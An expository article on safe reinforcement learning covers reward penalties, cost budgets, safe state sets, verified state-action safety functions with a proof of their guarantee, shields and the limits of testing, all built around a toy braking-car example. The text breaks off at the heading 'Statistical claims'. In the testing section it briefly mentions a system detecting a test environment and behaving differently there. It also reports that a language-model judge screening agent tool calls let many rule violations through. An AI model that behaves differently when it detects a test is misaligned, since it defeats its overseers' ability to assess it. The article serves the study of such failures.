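# Safe state sets and verified state-action safety functions in reinforcement learning

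## How a reinforcement learner works and why rewards do not make it safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many attempts, it learns to favour actions that lead to more reward. Engineers have applied the method to games, robots, data-centre cooling and healthcare. However, the agent's errors can cause harm. An agent learning to drive can crash the car while learning which actions to avoid, and it may still crash occasionally after training.

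Safe state sets and verified safety functions are one way to keep a reinforcement learner safe. An engineer specifies which states are safe, builds a function that returns 1 for an action in a given state only if a check has confirmed that the action is safe there, and restricts the agent to those actions. This requires a model of the system and a lot of work. Adjusting the reward takes much less work, but it does not guarantee safety.

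### States, actions and return

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

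A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state, and it may be random. One run from a starting state to an end is an episode, and the sequence of states and actions along the way is its trajectory. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards. Learning aims at the policy with the highest expected return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1}\right].$$

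Here $r_t$ is the reward for step $t$, counting from 0. $T$ on its own is the number of steps in the episode, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over all trajectories that the policy and chance can produce.

The policy with the highest expected return can still risk a very poor outcome. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) repeats an example from the 1990s with two policies. Leaving out a term common to both, the first has an expected return of 311 and the second 310, so the first is optimal. But the first can return as little as 44, while the second always returns 310, so most people with something to lose would choose the second.

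### A car and a wall

All sections use the same invented example of a car driving towards a wall. Its state is a pair (d, v), where d is the number of free cells between the car and the wall, from 0 to 6, and v is the speed, from 0 to 3 cells per step. That gives 7 × 4 = 28 states without a crash. At each step the agent chooses −1, 0 or +1. The speed changes by that amount, though never below 0 or above 3, and the car then moves forward by its *new* speed. If d falls below 0, the car has crashed. The transitions are deterministic, so the action +1 from (6, 0) always leads to (5, 1).

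For now, each step gives the car a reward of −1, and the episode ends when the car stands still at the wall, in state (0, 0), or crashes. The quickest way to reach the wall from (6, 0) without crashing uses the speeds 1, 2, 2, 1, 0. This takes five steps, so the return without discounting is −5.

### Exploration

The agent starts without knowing the transition function or the reward and has to discover both by trying actions, a process called exploration. In a common method, ε-greedy, the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action that looks best so far. García and Fernández point out that most exploration methods are "blind to the risk of actions" and may lead the agent into states that damage it or its surroundings.

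In the braking example, an untrained agent that starts in (6, 0) and picks among the three actions with equal probability crashes in about 89% of its episodes. No choice of reward changes that figure, because the agent learns the penalty for hitting the wall only by hitting it. By the time the car is in (2, 3), a crash is unavoidable. The car is still two cells from the wall, but even the hardest braking takes it to (0, 2), where every action leads to a crash. The agent needs repeated crashes to trace the penalty back to the earlier mistake that caused it.

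Practice makes crashes less frequent but does not eliminate them. An agent that has already found the five-step drive may still explore with ε = 0.1. In the last two states before it parks, (1, 2) and (0, 1), two of the three actions cause an immediate crash. The agent therefore has a one in fifteen chance of crashing in each state, and about 13% of the drives that reach (1, 2) hit the wall. Designers can reduce ε as training goes on, but this only helps prevent later crashes.

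### Penalties

The obvious remedy is to penalize crashing, but the penalty must be large enough. In the example, the fastest possible crash comes on the fourth step, one step sooner than the fastest clean stop. With a crash penalty of 0.5, crashing has a return of −4.5 and parking has a return of −5, so the optimal policy drives into the wall. For a car that starts in (6, 0), any penalty above 1 gives parking the higher return.

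When outcomes depend on chance, the learner weighs the penalty against the possible gain. Suppose the road is sometimes slippery, and a bold drive saves one step when it works but leaves the return 99 lower than the careful drive when it ends in a crash. The bold drive has the higher expected return whenever it crashes less than 1% of the time. If the loss is 999 instead, the threshold is 0.1%. For every finite loss, there is some level of risk below which the bold drive has the higher expected return.

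Designers often badly misjudge how heavily to penalize failures. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) took published reward functions for learned driving and compared the return of a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway with that of a trip in which the car never leaves its parking place. Of the nine reward functions for which they could make this comparison, seven gave the crash a higher return.

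Knox and colleagues then calculated how many kilometres per collision a policy must average under each of the nine reward functions to score better than staying parked. Even under the strictest, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 are estimated to and still beat staying parked. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where the comparison is unfair.) A heavy penalty can teach an agent that still drives badly never to move, so they suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it as the driving improves. That may help the learning, but it makes the penalty lightest when the agent crashes most.

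Penalties can work if they are large enough. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved in *Safe Value Functions* that some finite penalty is always enough for a system without randomness, provided that the system fails within a bounded time once failure is unavoidable. With any penalty above that threshold, every optimal controller avoids failure wherever it can be avoided, and loses nothing on the task. For the braking car, a penalty above 1 is enough from (6, 0). From (4, 1), the car can crash in two steps but needs four to park, so the penalty has to exceed 2. A penalty above 2 is enough from every state in which the car can still avoid the wall.

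The size of the threshold is the practical problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives a sufficient condition for a penalty $C$ that the agent pays at every step after a failure:

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

Here $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest ordinary rewards, and a system that can no longer avoid failure will fail within $H^*$ steps. The formula divides by $\gamma^{H^*}$ because discounting reduces the weight of a distant failure, especially when $\gamma$ is low. With rewards between 0 and 1 and failure up to 50 steps away, the penalty must be above about 0.65 for a discount factor of 0.99 and above 193 for a factor of 0.9. Using the formula requires knowing $H^*$, and Massiani and colleagues say that computing the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible.

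A very large penalty for unsafe states works in theory, but Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) found in *ROSARL* that large penalties lengthen training, while small ones leave unsafe behaviour in place. They use a weaker sense of "safe" for environments with chance in them, where a safe policy makes the probability of reaching an unsafe state as small as possible, though not necessarily zero. The penalty that achieves this depends on how long the task can take and how much the agent's actions influence the outcome. Both are hard to measure from experience, so their algorithm estimates the penalty as it learns. In a random environment, the agent raises the penalty gradually, each time it enters an unsafe state.

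All these theorems describe the optimal policy, which is the result of perfect learning. They do not cover the attempts a learner makes before then, or a final policy that is less than optimal.

### Budgets

The other common remedy takes safety out of the reward and gives it a separate account. In a constrained MDP each step has a cost $c(s,a)$ as well as a reward, for example 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The agent maximises expected return subject to

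$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_{T-1}\right] \le d,$$

where $c_t$ is the cost of step $t$ and $d$ is the budget. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the most popular ways to state the problem, partly because the cost has the same mathematical form as the return and familiar algorithms carry over.

This is an improvement because the designer states a tolerable amount of harm directly instead of guessing the exchange rate between crashes and minutes. But the budget still applies to an average. If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and the budget is 0.01, a policy that crashes in 1% of episodes satisfies the constraint exactly. If episodes are independent, its chance of completing 1,000 without a crash is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. The probability of at least one crash passes one half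 after 69 episodes.

The average cost is less informative when costs can add up within an episode. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a policy with no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten costs four times the budget.

They also tested agents trained with five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks in which a robot must reach goals among hazards. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Several algorithms exceeded the budget even on average, which they were supposed to keep within it. On the task that all five attempted, the three with good returns had mean costs of 47 to 52 against a budget of 25. The only one to meet the budget had almost stopped doing the task, with a return of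 2.9 compared with about 25 for the best, and its worst tenth of episodes still had an average cost of 139. These figures rest on one to four training runs each, so the exact multiples are unreliable, but no policy came close to keeping its worst tenth of episodes within budget. Results were better on simulated running tasks, where several methods brought the worst episodes within budget without losing much return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this works when episodes that are both safe and rewarding are common enough to learn from.

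A budget of zero is the right goal, because costs are never negative and an expected cost of zero therefore means that harm has probability zero. But the agent still estimates expected cost from its own trajectories, and it has to incur some cost before the estimate is useful. Nangue Tasse and colleagues ran two constrained algorithms with the threshold at zero, on a task where any collision ended the episode, and report that such methods often violated the constraint. More recently, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the established constrained methods generally do not guarantee that the constraint holds throughout learning.

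### Three degrees of safety

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) writes a safety requirement as an inequality $c_k \le 0$ that must hold at each time step $k$. It sorts promises to meet this requirement into three levels by strength.

A method with *soft constraints* encourages the learner to satisfy the inequality but does not guarantee that it will. Reward penalties and limits on expected cost are both soft constraints, although the word "constrained" may suggest a guarantee.

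Under a *probabilistic guarantee*, the inequality holds with at least a stated probability. Brunke and colleagues state this probability for each time step, whereas the joint chance constraint in the survey by Wachi and colleagues limits the probability of reaching *any* unsafe state during the whole episode. If steps are independent, a 99.9% chance of safety at each step gives only about a 37% chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps. Mestres and colleagues use the whole-episode version, and their algorithm bounds, with high probability, how far the policy can stray from its constraint during training. The bound includes an error term that depends on the number of trial runs per update and the bias of the algorithm's estimates. They used the algorithm to train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, and acknowledge that the practical version does not meet all the assumptions of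 the theory.

A *hard guarantee* means that the inequality holds at every step of every trajectory that the model of the system allows. Krasowski and colleagues call a method "provably safe" only if it provides this guarantee during both training and use. They exclude methods that train an agent freely and then verify the finished policy, because these methods do not prevent crashes during training.

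Some tasks don't need a hard safety guarantee. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends soft constraints for exploration in simulation, or where the system can recover from a violation, such as briefly going too fast. It recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, such as a road collision or a breach of voltage limits in a power system. Simulated crashes hurt nobody, so the argument for a hard guarantee starts when learning, or even just fine-tuning, moves to a real machine.

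A soft-constraint method can start with no model and let the agent learn about danger from experience, but a hard guarantee has to rule out every crash, including the first. The information about what leads to a crash must therefore come from somewhere other than crashing. Krasowski and colleagues require a model that covers everything safety-relevant the real system can do, and they say provably safe reinforcement learning does not apply where nobody can supply one.

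## Safe states, the safety function and the guarantee they give

Krasowski and colleagues base their hard guarantee on definitions of which states are safe and which actions a check has confirmed as safe. The proof takes only a few lines, but the definitions need more care because the natural way to test an action, checking the state it leads to next, does not rule out every crash.

### The sets and the function

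The set of safe states, $S_s$, contains every state in which the system meets all safety requirements at that moment. The braking car's only requirement is not to have hit the wall, so its $S_s$ consists of the 28 states without a crash. Krasowski and colleagues do not restrict the form of the requirements. A system may have to remain stable, avoid a moving region, or do things in a certain order. If a requirement depends on something missing from the usual state, such as how long a car has waited at a stop sign, the engineer adds that information to the state.

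The safety function, written $\varphi$, takes a state and an action and returns 1 or 0:

$$\varphi(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if a check has confirmed that } a \text{ is safe in } s,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A 0 may mean that the action is unsafe, or only that the check failed to confirm that it is safe. Real checks often miss safe actions, but some definitions blur this distinction. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026), on drone flight, adopts the function but sets it to 1 if the pair "is safe". Taken literally, this gives every safe pair a 1, including pairs that a check fails to confirm.

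An action is safe in a state if every possible next state is in $S_s$ and the agent can go on choosing actions that keep it there. All such actions together form the set $A_s(s)$. The actions that $\varphi$ has confirmed form the set $A_\varphi(s)$, and

$$A_\varphi(s)\subseteq A_s(s)\subseteq A,$$

where $A$ contains all actions. The right-hand inclusion holds because some actions may be unsafe. The left-hand one holds because $\varphi$ may miss safe actions but must never confirm an unsafe one. A function that meets this demand is sound.

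The verified states, $S_\varphi$, are those with at least one verified action. They form a subset of $S_s$, often a proper one. For example, a crash is unavoidable from the state (2, 3), so a sound function cannot verify any action there, but the state belongs to $S_s$ because the car has not crashed yet. Such states are dangerous but not unsafe, and the car has four of them: (0, 2), (0, 3), (1, 3) and (2, 3).

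The designer accepts wrong 0s from $\varphi$ but rules out wrong 1s, because wrong 1s are much more harmful. For example, at (3, 2) the car is three cells from the wall and moving at speed 2. The quickest drive from (6, 0) passes through this state and keeps its speed there. If $\varphi$ wrongly returns 0 for keeping speed, the car has to brake and parks after six steps instead of five. If $\varphi$ wrongly returns 1 for accelerating, the car can reach (0, 3) and will then hit the wall.

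In most checks, this one-sided error comes from an over-approximation, a computed set that contains every state the action can lead to and possibly some others. If every state in the set is acceptable, so is every possible outcome. Otherwise the function returns 0, even if the action could never lead to the unacceptable states.

### Looking beyond the next state

An action can lead to a state in $S_s$ from which a crash is unavoidable, so checking that the next state is in $S_s$ is not enough to confirm the action. At (3, 2), all three actions pass this test because none causes an immediate crash. Braking leads to (2, 1), keeping speed to (1, 2), and accelerating to (0, 3). But from (0, 3), even the hardest braking leaves the car at speed 2 with no free cells, so it crashes. Of the car's 84 state-action pairs, 66 pass the test, and 12 of those lead to a dangerous state.

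Published definitions can have this gap. *SafeAdapt* (2026) describes a state as unsafe if the agent is experiencing a violation in it, and an action as safe if it guarantees that the next state is safe. Under these descriptions, accelerating at (3, 2) is a safe action.

The next state therefore needs a verified action of its own. Written out in full, the condition on the function is

$$\varphi(s,a)=1\ \text{ only if }\ s\in S_s \text{ and, for every possible } s',\ s'\in S_s \text{ and } A_\varphi(s')\neq\emptyset.$$

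The condition is recursive, since $\varphi$ appears on both sides through $A_\varphi$. In short, a verified action must start in $S_s$ and can lead only to states in $S_\varphi$. Accelerating at (3, 2) now fails, because (0, 3) can have no verified action. Keeping speed passes if the function also verifies braking at (1, 2), braking at (0, 1) and standing still at (0, 0). Standing still at (0, 0) leads back to (0, 0), so no further pairs need to be verified.

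A next state $s'$ is "possible" if the transition function gives it a probability above zero, however small. A skid that happens one time in a million counts as much as one that happens every time, so the guarantee is hard rather than probabilistic.

The requirement that $s$ itself is in $S_s$ matters for systems that can return to $S_s$ after leaving it. For example, a drone that has strayed out of its permitted airspace may have an action that brings it back permanently. Without this requirement, the function could verify that action, and $S_\varphi$ would then contain a state outside $S_s$. The requirement is redundant for the car, because a crash ends the episode.

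Soundness is weaker than this condition. For example, a function that returns 1 for keeping speed at (3, 2) and 0 for everything else is sound, since the one action it confirms is safe. But one step later the car is in (1, 2), where no action is verified, so an agent restricted to verified actions has no action it can take.

### The guarantee and its proof

Proposition 1 in the paper by Krasowski and colleagues guarantees that, if the system starts in a verified state, there is a sequence of verified actions that keeps it in $S_s$ until the end of the episode.

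We prove by induction on the time step $t$ that $s_t$ is in $S_\varphi$ at every step. This holds at $t=0$ by assumption. Suppose it holds at step $t$. Then $s_t$ has at least one verified action, by the definition of $S_\varphi$. Whichever verified action the agent takes, every possible next state is in $S_\varphi$ by the condition on $\varphi$, so $s_{t+1}$ is in $S_\varphi$. Every state on the trajectory is therefore in $S_\varphi$, and is safe because $S_\varphi \subseteq S_s$.

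Krasowski and colleagues write that $\varphi(s,a)=1$ "if" the next state is safe and has a verified action, but the induction needs "only if" to rule out crashes. With "if", a function could return 1 for every state-action pair, including accelerating at (3, 2), and still meet the condition. "If and only if" would be stricter than necessary, because the function would then have to return 1 for every safe action.

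The proof also establishes more than the proposition states, because it lets the agent take *any* verified action at each step, for any reason. The agent can act at random, follow a half-trained policy or change its policy after every step, so the guarantee holds from the first episode onward. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for any sequence of policies that any learning algorithm produces, and *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) has a similar proposition for every strategy that an agent could follow under a shield, the component that restricts it to verified actions.

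When outcomes are random, the safe "sequence" of actions may be impossible to fix in advance. For example, a gust may push a drone left or right, and the correction for one makes the other worse, so no fixed list of actions would work. The agent can still observe the state it reaches and pick a verified action for that state, which is all the induction requires.

The guarantee requires a verified starting state. No safety function can keep a car safe if it starts in (2, 3). Oh and colleagues likewise assume that every training episode starts in a state from which the agent can remain safe.

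### From no verified actions to every safe one

Many functions satisfy the condition. The simplest returns 0 everywhere. It is sound because it never verifies an unsafe action. But it has no verified states, so the proposition applies to no starting state. A slightly better function verifies braking or keeping speed for a car that is standing still. It has seven verified states, and in each of them the car stays where it is forever.

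There are two more useful functions for the car. The first verifies only braking in each of the 24 states that are not dangerous. It lets a fast car brake to a stop, but a car that has stopped short of the wall can never move again. The second verifies every action that leaves the speed at 0 or 1 without a crash. It lets a slow car creep up to the wall, but it verifies nothing at speed 3, because even braking leaves the speed at 2.

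The two safety functions can be combined by taking the larger of their values for each state-action pair, so that an action counts as verified if either function verifies it. The car can then brake from speed 3 and creep the rest of the way, which neither function allows on its own. The combination still satisfies the condition. If it returns 1 for a pair, at least one of the two functions returns 1 for that pair. Every possible next state is therefore safe and has an action verified by that function, so the combination verifies that action too.

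The same argument works for any number of functions. Combining all those that satisfy the condition gives one at least as permissive as each of them, so a largest safety function exists. It returns 1 for exactly the safe actions, so $A_\varphi(s)=A_s(s)$. For the car, it verifies 54 of the 84 state-action pairs. A later section explains how to compute it when the states can be listed.

Oh and colleagues reach the same result through sets of states. In a control invariant set, every state has an action that keeps the system inside the set, whatever happens. The verified states of a function that meets the condition form such a set. Suppose that some policy could stay safe forever from a state outside the largest control invariant set within $S_s$. The states from which this policy stays safe would form another control invariant set. Joining the two sets would give a larger one, which is a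 contradiction. Every policy therefore has some chance of failing from a state outside the largest set, so a policy that sometimes picks an action that could leave the set also has some chance of failing.

The largest safety function blocks only actions that could lead to a state from which the agent can no longer be certain of avoiding failure, so its hard guarantee does not rest on an arbitrary choice of what to forbid. Work on shields uses the same concept under another name. The "maximally-permissive winning strategy" in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) allows any action that belongs to at least one strategy that never visits an unsafe state.

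The argument no longer holds once the designer accepts some risk. Suppose an episode may end in a crash with probability at most 1%, and each of two shortcuts on the road has a 1% chance of a crash. A shield can allow either shortcut but not both, because an agent that took both would exceed the limit. This conflict doesn't arise under a hard guarantee, where allowing one safe action never rules out another. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) finds that when some risk is accepted, there are generally many shields that can't allow anything more, and none that allows everything the others do.

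### The last step of an episode

Krasowski and colleagues make an exception for the last state of a fixed-length episode. No action follows it, so they count it as verified if it is in $S_s$, whether or not it has a verified action.

The exception makes the safety of an action depend on how much time is left. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, write this out for episodes of $H$ steps. At the last step, the set to avoid, $U_H$, contains only the unsafe states. For earlier steps they work backwards:

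$$U_h = U_{h+1}\cup\{s \mid \text{for every } a,\ \Delta_h(s,a)\cap U_{h+1}\neq\emptyset\}.$$

Here $\Delta_h(s,a)$ is the set of possible next states. The formula adds the states in which every action might lead into $U_{h+1}$. An action is safe at step $h$ if none of its possible next states is in $U_{h+1}$, and every action counts as safe at step $H$. Working backwards from a fixed final step determines the function's value for every state-action pair, but without a final step, the function that returns 0 everywhere is always valid.

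Under this definition, accelerating at (3, 2) is safe when the car has one move left, because the episode ends in (0, 3), just before the crash, but it is not safe with two moves left. In total, 66 state-action pairs are safe with one move left, 57 with two, and 54 with three or more.

That may be acceptable in a simulation that resets after each episode. But a real car still exists when the episode is over, and a function of this kind would let the agent end the episode at speed 3 against the wall. Requiring the last state to belong to a control invariant set, for example the states in which the car is standing still, prevents this. It also removes the time dependence, provided that the requirements stay the same. Where they change, as when a pedestrian crosses the road, engineers can give each time step its own safe set, as *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025)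 does, or include the time in the state.

### Two meanings of "safe state"

Papers define a safe state differently. In some, it is any state in which the system meets the requirements now. In others, the system must also be able to keep meeting them. The car has 28 safe states under the first definition and 24 under the second.

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, note the inconsistency and choose the first meaning. In this sense, a robot that has stumbled beyond recovery but has not yet hit the ground is still in a safe state. They call such a state "unviable", and a state from which the robot can stay safe "viable". In their algorithm, viability holds only with high probability over a limited time, because they allow for unbounded noise. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) makes the same distinction between user-specified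 safe states and viable ones.

*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) uses the second meaning. In its example, a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from the curb is not in a safe state, although it has hit nothing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* also calls both violations and the states that inevitably lead to them "unsafe". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) treats the problem as a game against the environment. It uses "safe states" in the first meaning and calls the states from which the agent can keep the game safe the "winning region".

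| Work | Meets the requirements now | Can go on meeting them | Meets them now but cannot go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisele and colleagues | safe | viable | safe but unviable |
| *Learning Barrier Certificates* | user-specified safe | viable | irrecoverable |
| *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* | safe | in the winning region | no separate term |
| Xiong and colleagues | safe | no separate term | potentially unsafe |
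| *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* | not unsafe | safe | irrecoverable |
| *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* | not a safety violation | safe | irrecoverable |

Checking the next state is enough only with the second meaning, because a safe next state then comes with a way to continue. With the first meaning, the check lets the car accelerate at (3, 2).

*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) also merges the two. It defines $S_s$ by the requirements alone, then cites Proposition 1 for the assumption that *every* state in $S_s$ has a sequence of actions that keeps the system safe, and checks only the next state. But Proposition 1 covers only verified states. The check is valid if the assumption holds, as it does when $S_s$ is a control invariant set, an option the paper discusses. If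 someone copies the check and fills $S_s$ with all states that are not crashes, the safety function will wrongly return 1 for some state-action pairs.

The same researcher may use both meanings. Krasowski's 2024 dissertation, *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, describes a state as unsafe if a car is so close to the one in front that a collision is inevitable if that car brakes suddenly. This example uses the second meaning, because no collision has happened yet.

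### Earlier forms of the idea

Restricting a learner to actions with a known effect is at least two decades older than this notation. In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Perkins and Barto (2002) used Lyapunov functions, a tool from control engineering. A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number that falls as the system runs. Perkins and Barto designed the agent's actions so that every one of them lowers this number. If each step lowers it by at least $\Delta$ until the system reaches a target set, then a system that starts at value $L$ reaches the set within $L/\Delta$ steps, rounded up. Until then, the value never rises above $L$, which limits how far the system can stray. As with $\varphi$, the agent can choose freely among the permitted actions.

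The experiments used a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly, so the agent had to build up energy by swinging it back and forth. One agent could choose only between two controllers that both always add energy. It got the pendulum upright in every trial. The agent with the least built-in knowledge did so in about half of its first ten test trials.

After training, however, the restricted agent took 21.0 seconds on average to reach the goal, while two less restricted agents took 19.8 and 19.5. Pushing against the pendulum's motion can sometimes save time by turning it around sooner, but the restriction ruled this out. The energy stayed within its limit for all three agents, so the restriction had blocked safe actions. But it also guaranteed that the pendulum would reach the goal. A safety function doesn't guarantee this, because an agent that stands still forever can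 satisfy $\varphi$.

In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues introduced a "safety function" that gives grades instead of a yes or no. They call a transition fatal if its reward falls below a threshold, and a state supercritical if no policy can guarantee avoiding a fatal transition from there. A state is critical if the agent can still avoid a fatal transition but also has an action that might cause one or lead to a supercritical state. The remaining states are safe. This definition of safe is stricter than either meaning above. Of the car's 28 states, 12 are safe in this sense, 12 are critical, including (3, 2), and 4 are supercritical.

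The test case is a simplified gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but above half of the maximum fuel level the combustion chamber develops a humming that grows from step to step and can damage the machine. A reward below −1 is fatal. With fuel at 0.9 and humming at 1, the turbine seems to be running very well, with a reward of about 3.2, but its equations imply that, as with the car at (2, 3), the agent can no longer avoid a fatal outcome. Even if it cuts the fuel at every step, the humming reaches about 8.9 on the sixth step and the reward drops to about −1.7.

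The safety function of Hans and colleagues estimates the lowest reward the agent would receive if it took a given action and then switched to a backup policy, a controller that leads back to familiar, safe states. Existing plants often already have a suitable controller. In two experiments, one with a ready-made backup policy and one with a backup policy learned from 324 recorded transitions, the agent explored most of the safely reachable states without a fatal transition. The learned backup policy was less safe, so the safety function ruled out some actions unnecessarily and the agent explored less. The data from both experiments were still enough to learn policies with average rewards of 1.13 to 1.17, compared with an optimum of 1.17.

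Hans and colleagues learned the safety function because they thought engineers could hardly specify one in advance for a practical application. They fitted a curve to the lowest rewards seen so far and used it to judge actions that the agent had never tried. These estimates can be too high or too low, so the method does not rule out assigning 1, the value for safe, to an unsafe action.

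## Why no guarantee can be stated without a way to check safety

A safety function fitted to past rewards, like the one Hans and colleagues learned, can prevent many failures but guarantees nothing. Krasowski and colleagues write more generally that unless engineers can verify the safety of states and actions, "no formal claims about the safety of a system can be made". This is mostly right, but it requires slightly more than a guarantee needs.

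### What a guarantee asserts

If $S_0$ is the set of starting states and $p$ the number of steps, a hard guarantee has the form

$$\text{for all } s_0\in S_0,\ \text{all possible trajectories } s_0,s_1,\dots,s_p\ \text{and all } t\le p:\quad s_t\in S_s.$$

To make this statement meaningful, an engineer needs a condition that is true or false of each state, here membership in $S_s$, and a model that determines which trajectories are possible. To know that the statement is true, the engineer also needs a check whose positive results are reliable. An unchecked system may be safe, but nobody can guarantee that it is.

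Suppose the car's only requirement is to "drive carefully". Keeping speed at (3, 2) takes the car to (1, 2), which one engineer may call careful and another reckless. No proof can resolve their disagreement, because they already agree on where the car goes. Even a precise condition can be more lenient than it sounds. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often settle for "legal" or "passive" safety, which does not count an unavoidable collision caused by someone else as a violation.

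Without a model, any state could follow any action, so a sound function must return 0 everywhere. A very cautious model allows few guarantees. In a model where braking might fail at any step and leave the speed unchanged, a moving car might never stop, so the engineer can verify only the seven states in which the car is standing still. An optimistic model is worse because it produces false guarantees. If the real brakes take effect one step late, the safety function computed for the original car still returns 1 for keeping speed at (3, 2), but the car then hits the wall. As Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) write in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the guarantee always depends on the model, and a shield cannot prevent a danger that the model leaves out.

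An unreliable check gives no guarantee, however often it is right. In *Soteria*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) compared several checks on language-model agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by calling software tools, for example to cancel a flight. They ran 207 tasks with each of four models and counted violations of formally written rules. Without any check, the agents committed 305 violations. When a language model judged each call in advance, they committed 249, and in five of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark the judge did not reduce violations. With the researchers' system, which blocks every call that breaks a rule, there were none. This is expected because the system enforces the same rules they used to count violations, but the other two totals show how much a fallible judge can let through.

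Learning can make an unreliable safety check fail more often. If the check wrongly approves an action that raises the return, the agent learns to choose that action more often, so an error rate measured on typical actions may be far below the rate the agent encounters.

### Testing

Testing needs no safety function. An engineer runs the policy many times and counts the violations. If the true violation rate is $q$ per episode and the episodes are independent, the probability of $n$ episodes without a violation is $(1-q)^n$. With 95% confidence, a clean record therefore limits the rate to

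$$q_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a policy completes 1,000 test episodes without a crash, the 95% upper confidence limit on its crash rate is about 0.3%. A policy that crashes in 0.2% of episodes has a 14% chance of passing this test. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million crash-free episodes, and no finite number lowers it to zero.

People can easily read too much into a clean record. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) suggest that a self-driving car that has driven a million miles without an intervention "probably" fails less than once per million miles. Confidence in that figure is only about 63%, and at 95% confidence the upper limit is three failures per million miles. They add that even this limit could stop holding if people start driving more aggressively around self-driving cars.

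The limit applies only to the policy and the conditions in the test. A car that parks perfectly from (6, 0) in five steps never visits (4, 1). In that state the same policy might accelerate until it hits the wall, and repeating the test from (6, 0) would never reveal this. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the more troubling possibility that a system detects features of the test environment and behaves differently there.

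If a learning agent updates its policy after every episode, then 1,000 clean episodes test 1,000 policies once each, and a single clean episode rules out only violation rates above 95%. The engineer could test each new policy at length, but the tests could cause the crashes they are meant to rule out. Checking each action avoids this problem, because the proof of Proposition 1 holds however the policy changes.

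Testing can amount to proof when the system is simple enough. The braking car has 84 state-action pairs, and trying each pair once would reveal the whole transition function, though it would cause 18 crashes. This works only if each pair always has the same outcome, and that assumption is already part of a model.

### Proving a finished policy safe

Engineers can also prove a finished policy safe without a function that checks individual actions. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, did this for neural network policies that steer simulated cars and drones. Their verifier takes a region of starting states and, for each step up to $K$, computes a box that contains every state the policy could reach at that step. If no box overlaps the unsafe region, the policy is safe for $K$ steps from every state in the starting region.

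The boxes become looser with every step, so the verifier soon fails to confirm even a safe controller. Wu and colleagues therefore trained their controllers to be easy to verify. They first trained for one verifiably safe step, then for two, and kept returning to the regions that had come close to failing. When one controller did not work for all starting states, they trained others for the rest. They verified horizons up to ten times as long as those of earlier methods. In their example of a drone flying between obstacles, they aimed to verify safety for 50 steps.

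This method does not need $\varphi$, but it does need a set of unsafe states, a model and a sound verifier. Wu and colleagues assume that the model, a neural network used in place of the real dynamics, is known. The proof also covers less than Proposition 1. It does not cover training, and it no longer holds once further training changes the controller. It also covers only the steps up to $K$, so, as with a safety function for a fixed-length episode, the system may be about to crash when the coverage ends.

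A policy that is provably safe without a time limit yields a safety function. The function returns 1 for the action the policy picks in each state the policy can reach, and 0 for everything else. For the car, the policy "always brake" gives the brake-only safety function with its 24 verified states. So a proof about a whole policy is a special case of the state-action form, with one verified action per state.

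### Statistical claims

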